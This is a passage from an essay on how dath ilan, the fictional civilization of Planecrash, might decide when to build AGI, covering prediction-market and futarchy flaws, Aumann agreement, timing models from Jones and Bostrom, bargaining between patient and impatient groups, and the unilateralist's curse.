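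Bob also has to worry that Alice won't repay him. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance she will repay if the world survives, he breaks even at a 36% chance of doom instead of 68%. An outsider who sees only the terms can't tell how much of Bob's worry is about doom and how much is about Alice defaulting. Alice could pledge her house and keep living in it, but few people have $200,000 to pledge. With so few traders, the terms might mostly depend on how badly one borrower wants cash.

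Small probabilities are harder still. The fair repayment on Bob's $50,000, if he is sure that Alice will pay, changes with the chance of doom like this:

| Chance of doom within five years | Fair repayment | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $63,814 | 5.0% |
| 1% | $64,459 | 5.2% |
| 10% | $70,905 | 7.2% |
| 68% | about $200,000 | 32% |

A 1% chance of extinction would add $645 over five years, as would a 1% chance that Alice skips town. Lawyers could easily cost more than that. Hanson concedes that betting markets seem to misprice long shots when trading is expensive. Yet a society might well refuse to accept a 1% risk of extinction to get AGI a few years early, so the market is weakest at probabilities that could determine whether to build or wait.

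Futarchy's prices also fail to reflect the risk of extinction. Suppose that waiting gives a welfare score of 100, while building AGI has a 60% chance of killing everyone, which scores 0, and otherwise gives a score of 200. The expected score from building is 80, so the society should wait. But suppose someone invests her savings in a contract that pays out the welfare score if the society builds. If she buys at 150, she gains 50 if she survives, and if she dies, the lost money no longer matters to her. Buyers will therefore bid the price up towards 200. Sellers have no reason to push it back down, since they can't spend what they win if everyone dies. The society then sees a predicted score near 200 for building, compared with 100 for waiting, and decides to build.

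Organizers can avoid this by running markets on questions that judges can settle before anyone builds AGI, such as whether an alignment method will pass a certain test by a certain date. These markets could be very useful, but people would still have to judge for themselves how likely humanity would be to survive AGI if the method passed.

Questions that take years to resolve also attract little money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 newsletter from the forecasting site Manifold, describes a trader who sees a five-year conditional contract at 50% and thinks 80% is right. The expected gain from buying it is 60%, but only 30% if there is an even chance that the bet is called off. A savings account at 4% would pay about 22% over the same period without any risk. A ten-point error wouldn't be worth correcting, because the expected gain would be less than the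 interest. Organizers could help by investing the stakes until the question resolves, but traders have shown more interest in other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that prediction markets had grown to billions of dollars a month, and that sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the two big platforms.

### Why the "build" price can look good

Even if traders did somehow price survival correctly, a conditional price would reflect what to expect if the society builds AGI, which can be very different from what building AGI would cause.

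The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), compares this to research on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Much of the gap arises because people with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. A trader pricing a bet on a stranger's death should still consider the stranger's vitamin D level, because it is evidence about these other traits. Anders_H raised the same objection to futarchy in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015).

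AGI in dath ilan would be an extreme case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the secret project has already solved alignment, and only the Keepers know whether it has. Building AGI gives a 95% chance of survival if alignment is solved and a 10% chance if it isn't. The Keepers will approve AGI only if alignment is solved, so traders should price survival at 95 cents on condition that Civilization builds. If waiting gives a 90% chance of survival, the prices favor building. But if an impatient Legislature built AGI because of those prices, without asking the Keepers, Civilization would have only a 27% chance of surviving (20% of 95% plus 80% of 10%).

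Traders can also have reasons to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the markets favor. Bets on the other developer are void. The markets put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she honestly corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, so she gets paid for her correction and loses no money on her false bets about B.

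Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes every expert honest in a market where the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues later found that restoring honesty requires the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option at least some chance, and to divide the payouts for each option by the probability of choosing it. An option with a 1% chance then pays 100 times as much when it is chosen. This exactly offsets the low probability, so experts no longer gain by steering the choice.

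For AGI, this fix is worse than the problem it solves, because civilization would have to build AGI with some probability even when everybody agreed that it would be fatal. If it held such a market every year with a 1% chance of building, it would have a 63% chance of building AGI within a century. Lowering the 1% toward zero would make the organizers' worst-case losses grow without limit. And if AGI killed everyone, the experts who had predicted this couldn't collect their enlarged payouts.

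### Two coins and a bronze bull

In 2025 Dynomight's argument about two coins set off a public dispute over whether futarchy could work at all. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and nobody knows which. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organizer flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

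Coin A is the better choice, but Dynomight argued that people should pay more for B, because somebody might find out before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the early buyers will profit. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the experiment, and coin B's nature was to be revealed a day before the market closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%. The Manifold newsletter accepted the result but compared it to gerrymandering, which is a real problem in republics but no reason to give up on them.

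In Bailey's experiment, the price had corrected by the time the market closed, so Dynomight described a second version in which the market might close at any time. Each day, the organizer is as likely to close the market as to reveal coin B.

The fair price of B before any news is then 59/79.5, or about 74 cents, because the bet counts in 79.5% of cases and wins in 59%. Half the time, the organizer closes the market before the news and flips B, the worse coin. Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% coin is a trivial mistake, but under the same rules B would trade at a higher price than A even if its chance of heads were only 43%.

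In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased, a kind of problem he has worried about since 1999. But he replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives between the price and the decision. His remedy is to add a third option at every step: flip A, flip B, or wait and decide later. If the decision immediately follows the price, no new information can arrive in between. This suits AGI rather well, since a society practicing restraint already chooses each year between building and waiting. He also recommends letting people with inside information trade. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests randomly cancelling about 5% of the changes that the market approves. That would be safe for AGI, because it could only cancel a decision to build, but he says it fixes only the estimates for not adopting a change,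 and those for adopting it can still be biased.

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias remains even when the market price alone determines the decision. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The bull would be a waste of money, but traders may believe that a market would approve it only when the economy is strong. They then pay more for welfare contracts that count only if the city builds the bull, and the higher price gets the bull approved. The market can reject a useful bailout for the same reason, if traders take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis. With AGI, traders might take approval as a sign that alignment was going well, and new safeguards as a sign that it wasn't.

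It is unclear how often this would happen. The essay says that the bias depends on market folklore, so traders who thought that only desperate cities build bulls would push the price the other way. Its main real-world evidence comes from Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like proposed car features. Bets were meant to count only if Ford tested the feature, and the less promising features traded far too high. Perhaps employees assumed that Ford would test only good ideas, but some untested features may also have been recorded as failures.

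Everyone in this argument, including Hanson, accepts that conditional prices can mislead when decision-makers know something important that traders don't. Dath ilan's Civilization has deliberately created that gap in knowledge about AGI. Hanson's solution is to let the insiders trade, and dath ilan does let the Keepers trade.

### The 97% forecast

The best-known price in dath ilan, a 97% chance that the frozen dead will be revived, comes from a market of this kind. In *Planecrash*, Keltham says this probability already accounts for everything that might go wrong with the technology or with Civilization. He finds it absurdly high for a forecast about the distant future, but accepts it because the Keepers can trade in those markets. The Keepers apparently think they could make thirty such statements and be wrong once.

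The reader who compiled the story's passages on AGI took this to mean that dath ilan has a better than 97% chance of solving alignment, and reports that Yudkowsky confirmed the interpretation in a private message. That may well be Yudkowsky's opinion, but it is harder to infer those odds from the market price.

Another reader objected that dath ilan might revive its dead without AGI. Careful people who never solved alignment, and never built an unaligned AGI, could still work out revival by slower means. If those means had a 96% chance of success and aligned AGI made revival certain, a 97% forecast of revival would fit with only a 25% chance of solving alignment. Others replied that reviving a human brain is so hard that nobody could be 97% sure of it without counting on some powerful form of AI. They may be right, but the market price can't confirm that judgment about neuroscience.

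Most traders have also never heard of AGI, so they can't be estimating whether Civilization will align it. One skeptic said that if the Keepers have enough money to outbid everybody else, the result is a press statement rather than a prediction market.

Anyone who bets against revival because AGI might kill everyone can't collect if it does. Traders who wanted to make money would set prices based only on outcomes in which people survive, so the market could show 97% even with a large chance of extinction. Keltham's figure includes extinction only if the Keepers push the price down without hope of profit, because they want the public number to be accurate. Someone who relies on the 97% is therefore trusting the Keepers' good faith as well as their judgment.

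### The Keepers' unexplained bids

The Keepers also use markets to discourage things. For example, they bet against teaching average children more computer science, and a later vote would settle the bet. Keltham says that what the Keepers bid against largely doesn't get done, and that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization that way.

Any such bid can reveal information about what the Keepers are hiding. Suppose that 1% of proposals lead towards AGI, and that the Keepers bid against 90% of those and 2% of the rest. An observer who already suspects what they are hiding, and sees them bid against a proposal, should raise the estimated chance that it leads towards AGI from 1% to 31%. If the Keepers bid against 20% of harmless proposals as decoys, the estimate rises only to about 4%, but Civilization loses a fifth of its harmless ideas. Keltham seems to sense the danger, since he remarks that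 compiling a public list of the Keepers' odd bids wouldn't be helpful.

A secret may already have leaked this way on Earth. Just before the secret operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, someone bet $32,000 that it would happen. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten put the winnings at over $400,000. Even without knowing who the bettor was, people could have wondered why they were so confident.

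If the Keepers stay out of the market, they protect the secret, but people who don't know the most important fact set the price. One reader suggested that a Keeper could work out what she would believe without her secrets and bet on that. That would also protect the secret, but the price still wouldn't reflect the danger she knows about.

Once the Keepers do trade, other people have good reason to stop. Someone who bets against a better-informed opponent loses on average, so sensible citizens will either copy the Keepers or stay away. The price then reflects little besides the Keepers' opinion. This defeats the market's purpose, which is to combine what thousands of people know, including any who can see that the experts have made a mistake.

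A defender of the Keepers answered that the whole purpose of these bids is to steer people away from danger. The Keepers guard the secret to stop dangerous computing, so if Civilization started advancing computers too quickly, they would have failed even if nobody had learned the secret. They have spent generations earning a reputation so that they can use an unexplained bid to tell people not to do something, and not to ask too hard why.

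This is a persuasive defense of giving a trusted group a veto. Designers of futarchy for cryptocurrency projects have run into a similar need. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that people can rig such markets in so many ways that human reviewers have to screen the proposals. But the Keepers could simply announce a veto. Betting adds almost no accountability here, though it should add some because forecasters lose money when they are wrong. The computer science bets count only if Civilization makes the push, so if the Keepers' bids stop it, everyone gets a refund and nobody learns whether the Keepers were right. If people went ahead anyway and the Keepers were right about a fatal danger, nobody would be left to hold the vote that settles the bet.

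Some readers suppose that the Keepers run a private market among themselves. Such a market would probably be dath ilan's best source of forecasts about AGI, since its traders would know the facts and could bet on the secret project's next results without alerting anyone. But it would have far fewer traders than a public market, all with much the same training, and no outsider could profit by correcting them.

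## Would well-informed people agree on how long to wait?

Suppose the Keepers told everyone in dath ilan what they know about AGI, and a billion people discussed it honestly. A well-known theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, they would all reach the same estimate of the danger. They could still disagree by more than a century about when to build AGI, because the best date also depends on how much each person minds waiting.

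### Why honest people shouldn't disagree about the odds

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both people reason correctly from their evidence and report their estimates honestly.

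Suppose Alice puts the chance that AGI would kill everyone at 10%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Alice infers from Bob's number that he has seen something alarming, even if he doesn't say what, so she raises her estimate. Bob finds her number a little reassuring, so he lowers his. They keep exchanging new estimates until neither can learn anything more from the other's. By then they agree, though they may never have discussed any evidence.

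In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out how little this resembles a real argument. Suppose Bob thinks useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice thinks they have a 90% chance. When Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%.

Aaronson found that reaching agreement wouldn't take absurdly long, although he had suspected that people disagree because it would. To agree within ε with probability 1 − δ, two people need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each knows. For a 90% chance of agreeing within ten percentage points, they need about a thousand messages, give or take a constant factor. Each message can be as short as two bits. The result extends to larger groups. If chains of at most six acquaintances connected all of dath ilan's billion people, the formula would give roughly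 36,000 messages per person.

The computing is harder. Aaronson also describes how people with limited computing power could imitate this conversation convincingly, but the work grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion in the same example. Also, although the two people are sure to agree with each other, the number they agree on could be badly wrong.

Aaronson thinks most real disagreement arises because people don't share a prior, and that we should stop assuming they do. The economist Hanson has argued that it is hard to justify favoring your own prior when you could have been born with someone else's. Aaronson replies that working out what you would believe with another person's prior is very different from adopting it. The dath ilani probably come closer to a shared prior than any people on Earth, since they have similar minds and nearly the same schooling. But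 the theorem also requires everyone to know everyone else's estimate, and the Keepers keep theirs secret. Prediction markets can also pool beliefs, but secrecy is a problem for them too.

Even if the Keepers spoke freely, the theorem would only imply equal probabilities. Alice could still care less about future generations than Bob does.

### The same forecast, 135 years apart

Suppose everyone agrees that building AGI today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that alignment research halves the risk every 25 years. After *t* years the risk is *p*(*t*) = 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/25). Suppose also that a success today is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the value of success to a given person falls at a rate *c* per year. Building AGI after *t* years is then worth exp(−*ct*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) to that person.

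Waiting longer makes the prize less valuable but improves the chance of getting it. The prize loses a fraction *c* of its value each year, while the risk *p* shrinks by a fraction *k* = ln 2/25, or about 2.8%. The best time to build is when the gain from waiting longer, *kp*, equals the loss, *c*(1 − *p*), which happens when the risk has fallen to *c*/(*c* + *k*).

| Value lost per year of waiting | Best time to build | Risk at that time |
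|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 20% |
| 0.5% | after 10 years | 15% |
| 0.1% | after 63 years | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | after 145 years | 0.4% |

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree on how long to wait. Anyone who loses more than about 0.7% a year should build immediately, while someone who loses 0.01% should wait until long after everyone now alive would normally have died.

Disagreements about the facts matter less here. If two people are equally patient but one thinks today's risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 20%, their preferred dates differ by at most 25 years. Some of the variation in *c* is also factual, since *c* depends on things like how many people die each year. But people who agree on those facts still have to decide how much each death or delay matters compared with everyone's survival.

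### How much risk is a better life worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much extinction risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI. He starts with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it.

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit, whereas at γ = 2 or higher it has a ceiling. Jones sets the starting point using American data, in which a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

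With γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with γ = 1.

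In a second version, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI and chooses only whether to go ahead. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, with and without a medical revolution that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespans |
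|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Once γ reaches 2, even infinite wealth adds little to the value of a year of life. On Jones's scale, an average American's year is already worth 6, and the maximum is 7. Longer lives add far more, because that maximum applies only to the value of each year. An extra century of life is also directly comparable to the years that extinction would take.

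Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and unchanged lifespans, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because more is at stake. If AI also doubles lifespans, discounting the future less raises it from 30% to 91%, because future people live longer too. People who agree that the future matters enormously could therefore still disagree about whether to take the risk if they disagree about how much AI would lengthen lives.

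Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and might therefore accept less risk. He also notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

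In Jones's model, poor people should gamble more readily than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Dath ilan is rich and comfortable, so most of its people would have little reason to risk extinction for more wealth. Longer life is the benefit most likely to tempt them.

### AGI as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at much shorter waits by considering only people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

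Bostrom assumes that an average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

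That calculation compares building now with never building. Bostrom's timing model has almost the same form as the waiting-time example, with the yearly chance of dying, 2.5%, in place of *c*. If the risk is 20% now and halves every 25 years, someone who cared only about their own lifespan should build immediately, because 2.5% is well above the 0.7% cutoff.

The best wait in other cases depends on how people value their own years of life. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

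| How people value years of life | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11 years | 76 years |
| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | build now | 7 years | 27 years |
| The same, and each added year matters less than the last | 1.1 years | 8 years | 32 years |

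In the last column, people who agree on the facts and care only about people now alive want AGI anywhere from 14 to 76 years from now. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system. He therefore suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. Dath ilan, by contrast, holds back computing itself. But the speedup is Bostrom's assumption, and his plan requires people to stop when AGI is ready to use, which is when rivals have the most to gain by continuing.

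Bostrom says his models don't settle which policy to adopt, and that he doesn't necessarily endorse considering only people now alive. Critics in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still objected to that restriction. Jan Kulveit complained that the calculation leaves out ordinary wishes, such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Another reader said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A defender answered that most people do put themselves and their living relatives first, and cited a survey in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

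One reader recalculated the waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about another thousand years. Even a little concern for future people is enough to overturn Bostrom's advice to hurry, at least when people stand to gain this much.

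The basic model doesn't support one reader's argument that if each generation calculates that it should wait three more years, nobody ever builds AGI. In the model, the risk falls while people wait, and each generation would build once the risk reached the same threshold. Bostrom describes a similar problem that is harder to dismiss. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but not if one coordinated worldwide body controlled the timing, as in dath ilan.

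### What freezing the dead changes

Bostrom's patient is in a hurry because death is final. In dath ilan it usually isn't, since Civilization freezes nearly everyone who dies and expects to revive 97% of them.

If revival is as good as never having died, a dath ilani with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying has only a 0.075% yearly chance of dying permanently. Using the lower figure as *c* in the example, where the risk starts at 20% and halves every 25 years, moves the best time to build from immediately to 73 years from now. Frozen people would also benefit from caution, because an AGI that killed everyone would presumably destroy them too.

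Freezing the dead also reduces disagreement by mostly removing one of the sharpest conflicts of interest in Bostrom's paper, the one between old and young. On Earth, a 90-year-old has much more reason to hurry than a 10-year-old. In dath ilan, both can expect to see the far future, with about the same 3% chance of missing it.

Waiting still means that frozen people miss whatever happens in the meantime, and that more people want their parents back every year. The 97% forecast may also assume that Civilization eventually builds an aligned AGI. If so, the forecast can't be a reason to wait forever.

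Bostrom agrees that better cryonics, as Earth calls such freezing, would lengthen the wait that is best for people now alive, and he thinks longer healthy lives would do so even more easily. He suspects that existing methods may already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody on Earth signs up. Dath ilan's advantage is largely that everyone there takes part.

### Whose interests count?

Those who prioritize people alive today would wait longer in dath ilan than on Earth, but not indefinitely. If alignment research stalled, they would eventually gain nothing more by waiting and might accept a substantial risk of building AGI.

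If future people count equally, much longer waits can be worthwhile. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The universe will remain habitable for so long that even a tiny change in the odds of survival matters more than a delay of centuries. Someone with this view should keep waiting as long as research is making AGI noticeably safer and no other danger is greater.

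Preventing suffering can require even more caution, because some failures might be worse than extinction. One reply to Bostrom warned that an AI aligned only with powerful people could leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. Suppose one failure in ten were fifty times as bad as success is good. Failure would then be six times as bad on average as in the original example, and even the person who wanted to build after 10 years should wait 74. The main argument for building sooner is that people and animals are already suffering, and AGI could help them.

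Others don't want the benefits of AGI at all. On the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why people couldn't accept the human condition, and imagined more than ten thousand years without AGI or radical life extension, in which everyone would grow old and die within about a century. Someone who wants this would oppose building AGI at any date, even if alignment improved. H.F. later stopped believing that a permanent halt to technological progress was realistic. Dath ilan's plan would disappoint people with this view too, since dath ilan intends to revive its dead eventually and, apparently, to build AGI.

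### Taking centuries to decide

Perhaps people who disagree about values would agree if they had more time to think. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long period, which he calls the "long reflection", working out what kind of future would be best. People would avoid irreversible decisions about humanity's future during this period. Even centuries of discussion would be a small delay compared with the billions of years that might follow.

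Hanson criticized the idea in 2021, arguing that small choices constantly add up to changes that are practically irreversible. Preventing all such changes would take a far stronger and more intrusive world government than preventing a few specific disasters. He also thought people would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it, and it might go on forever.

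Part of this criticism doesn't apply to dath ilan, because it restricts particular technologies and lets its cities try different ways of living, and Hanson accepts slowing change in a few areas for a limited time. But dath ilan's wait has no time limit, so his warning about how it would end still applies. If building AGI required everyone's consent, the most patient person would set the date, which in the example is 145 years from now, or never if anyone agrees with H.F.

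Thinking longer wouldn't necessarily lead people to agree, either. They might discover that some of their differences came from confusion, or they might find better arguments for the values they already had.

### Other dangers during the wait

A society that delays AGI can still be destroyed by something else. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that another catastrophe ends Civilization, and that a successful AGI would remove this danger. Everyone should then add 0.1% to their yearly loss from waiting. The most patient person's wait falls from 145 years to 60, and the person who would have waited 10 years now waits about 4. The gap between them shrinks from 135 years to about 56, because both face the same danger however patient they are.

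This is the tradeoff in Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. According to Bostrom, the best time to build AGI in Binder's model is when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as background dangers are lowering humanity's chance of survival. Binder was surprised at how easily the model could justify accepting a risk of a few percent.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, makes a broader case against stagnation. In Jones's summary of Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. A society may therefore pass through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can increase the danger in the short run but reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because it shortens the dangerous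 period and makes people more willing to give up consumption for safety.

If that is right, a pause in the middle of the dangerous period could be a terrible mistake. But the argument depends on how a society responds as it gets richer. Dath ilan already spends a great deal on safety and can limit dangerous technologies while other work continues, so it might be able to wait fairly safely without growing quickly. On Earth, the dangers of nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain during a pause on AGI alone, and Bostrom adds that AI systems already in use would remain dangerous.

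He also warns that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, the eventual leap to AGI might be more sudden and dangerous. Dath ilan avoids much of this risk by restricting computers, but it gives up whatever those computers could have done to cure diseases or stop a pandemic.

### Could a fair compromise satisfy people who are able to build?

When critics objected to Bostrom's focus on living people, he answered that living people's interests might have only some of the seats in a "moral parliament", where representatives of different ethical views negotiate. Such a parliament might, for example, reject both a 10-year wait and a 145-year wait and choose something in between.

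Suppose two equal groups share the forecast from the original example. The impatient group loses 0.5% a year and the patient group loses 0.01%. If the two value the prize equally, waiting about 34 years gives the highest total. Their scores for each date, out of 1, are:

| AGI built after | Impatient group | Patient group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| 34 years | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
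| 145 years | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.46 |

If the impatient group can build AGI by itself, it can choose its favorite date, so a compromise on timing alone would leave it worse off. But the patient group would gain more from a 34-year wait than the impatient group would lose, so it could compensate the impatient group and still benefit. *Planecrash* teaches a rule for fair division called the Shapley value. With two parties, it gives each what it could get alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating. Here the patient group would give the impatient group about 5% of the prize's value, and both would be better off than if the impatient group built AGI after 10 years.

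If the impatient group can't build AGI, the patient group can make everyone wait 145 years. Under the same rule, the *impatient* group would then give up about 18% of the prize to bring the date forward to 34 years. Being able to build AGI therefore greatly strengthens a group's bargaining position, even if nobody builds it. A society that compensated people according to this rule would give everyone else a reason to learn how to build AGI. If it refused to compensate them, as Yudkowsky's advice to ignore threats might suggest, it could provoke people who weren't bluffing and simply wanted AGI sooner.

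Compensation may not satisfy everyone, either. Money is of little use to someone who expects to die before AGI arrives. Freezing the dead and funding research on aging would help more, because they offer people extra life. But someone who thinks the delay is a crime against the people now suffering might refuse any compensation, and so might someone who wants the glory of building AGI first.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A majority vote would give the restraint a legitimacy that dath ilan's secret version lacks. Some people who lost the vote would accept the result because they thought the procedure was fair, but a vote can't stop a dissenter who is able to act alone.

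Progress on alignment may make agreement harder. Binder warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. In the two-group example, the impatient group is ready to build once research has cut the risk to 15%, while the patient group wants to wait until the risk is about forty times lower.

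## Could one person or small group break the restraint?

If a billion people hold back from building AGI and one team doesn't, the world gets AGI anyway. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount a Norse myth with the same structure. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so the goddess keeps him.

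Suppose a million people in dath ilan could build AGI if they tried, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of building it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it that year is 63%. To get the yearly failure risk down to 0.1%, Civilization would need to cut each person's chance to one in a billion, or keep each person's chance the same and cut the number of people able to build AGI to a thousand.

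In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether people will ever discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find some if science continues under existing institutions. He takes hope from the past four centuries, in which technology has made individuals far more powerful, yet violence between them has fallen because shared norms and institutions improved even faster.

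A society like dath ilan should be very good at that kind of improvement. But a falling average gives little reassurance when the outcome depends on the single worst case. Norway is one of the least violent countries, and Anders Behring Breivik still killed 77 people there.

In *the meeting of their minds*, a late thread of *Planecrash*, magic has made Keltham far more intelligent than he was in dath ilan, his home world. He realizes that dath ilan looks exactly as it would if its leaders secretly believed that anyone with enough computing power and the right forbidden knowledge could destroy it, and he concludes that they do believe this.

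### How good intentions add up to a bad decision

The person who breaks the restraint needn't be selfish or reckless. Suppose several people could each build AGI, and each wants to do it only if it would be good for the world. They have to estimate how good it would be, and their estimates contain errors. Whoever makes the biggest error in AGI's favor is the most likely to act. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

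Suppose AGI's true value is −1, so building it would be a mistake. Each person's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is positive builds AGI. Each person has a 16% chance of getting a positive estimate. With *N* people, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is 58% for five people and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the example is biased, and the average of twenty estimates would almost certainly be negative, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether AGI gets built.

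Making AGI a more obvious mistake would lower the risk but not eliminate it. If its true value were −5, only about one person in 3.5 million would misjudge it badly enough to act. Among a million people able to build it, there would be a 25% chance of finding at least one who would.

One person or group has sometimes decided for everyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done this and hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought nuclear secrecy let a security elite set policy without public scrutiny. A dath ilani who uncovered the secret about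 AGI could make nearly the same complaint.

### Would dath ilani training make people hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They could pool their information first, or adjust their own estimates to allow for the curse. Failing that, they could keep their opinions but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

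Dangerous information is awkward to pool. A dath ilani who works out how to build AGI can't safely ask around for second opinions, but she can tell the Keepers, as dath ilan's counterpart of Leo Szilard did with nuclear weapons. Telling them is a form of deference to an existing institution, which dath ilan seems to have taught well.

Adjusting one's own estimate takes some mathematics. In an example where an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, a person who alone could act should do so whenever they estimate its value to be above 0. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. If AGI's true value is −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four people acts from 50% to 9%.

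*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that good reasoners would make this kind of adjustment without being told to. Suppose 15 scientists each decide separately whether to publish a risky paper, and each has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. If one of them has evidence in favor of publishing, her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If they each follow their evidence, their silence means that all 14 have evidence against publishing, so she should stay silent too. But the others can reason the same way, and if everyone stays silent regardless of their evidence, she learns nothing from their silence.

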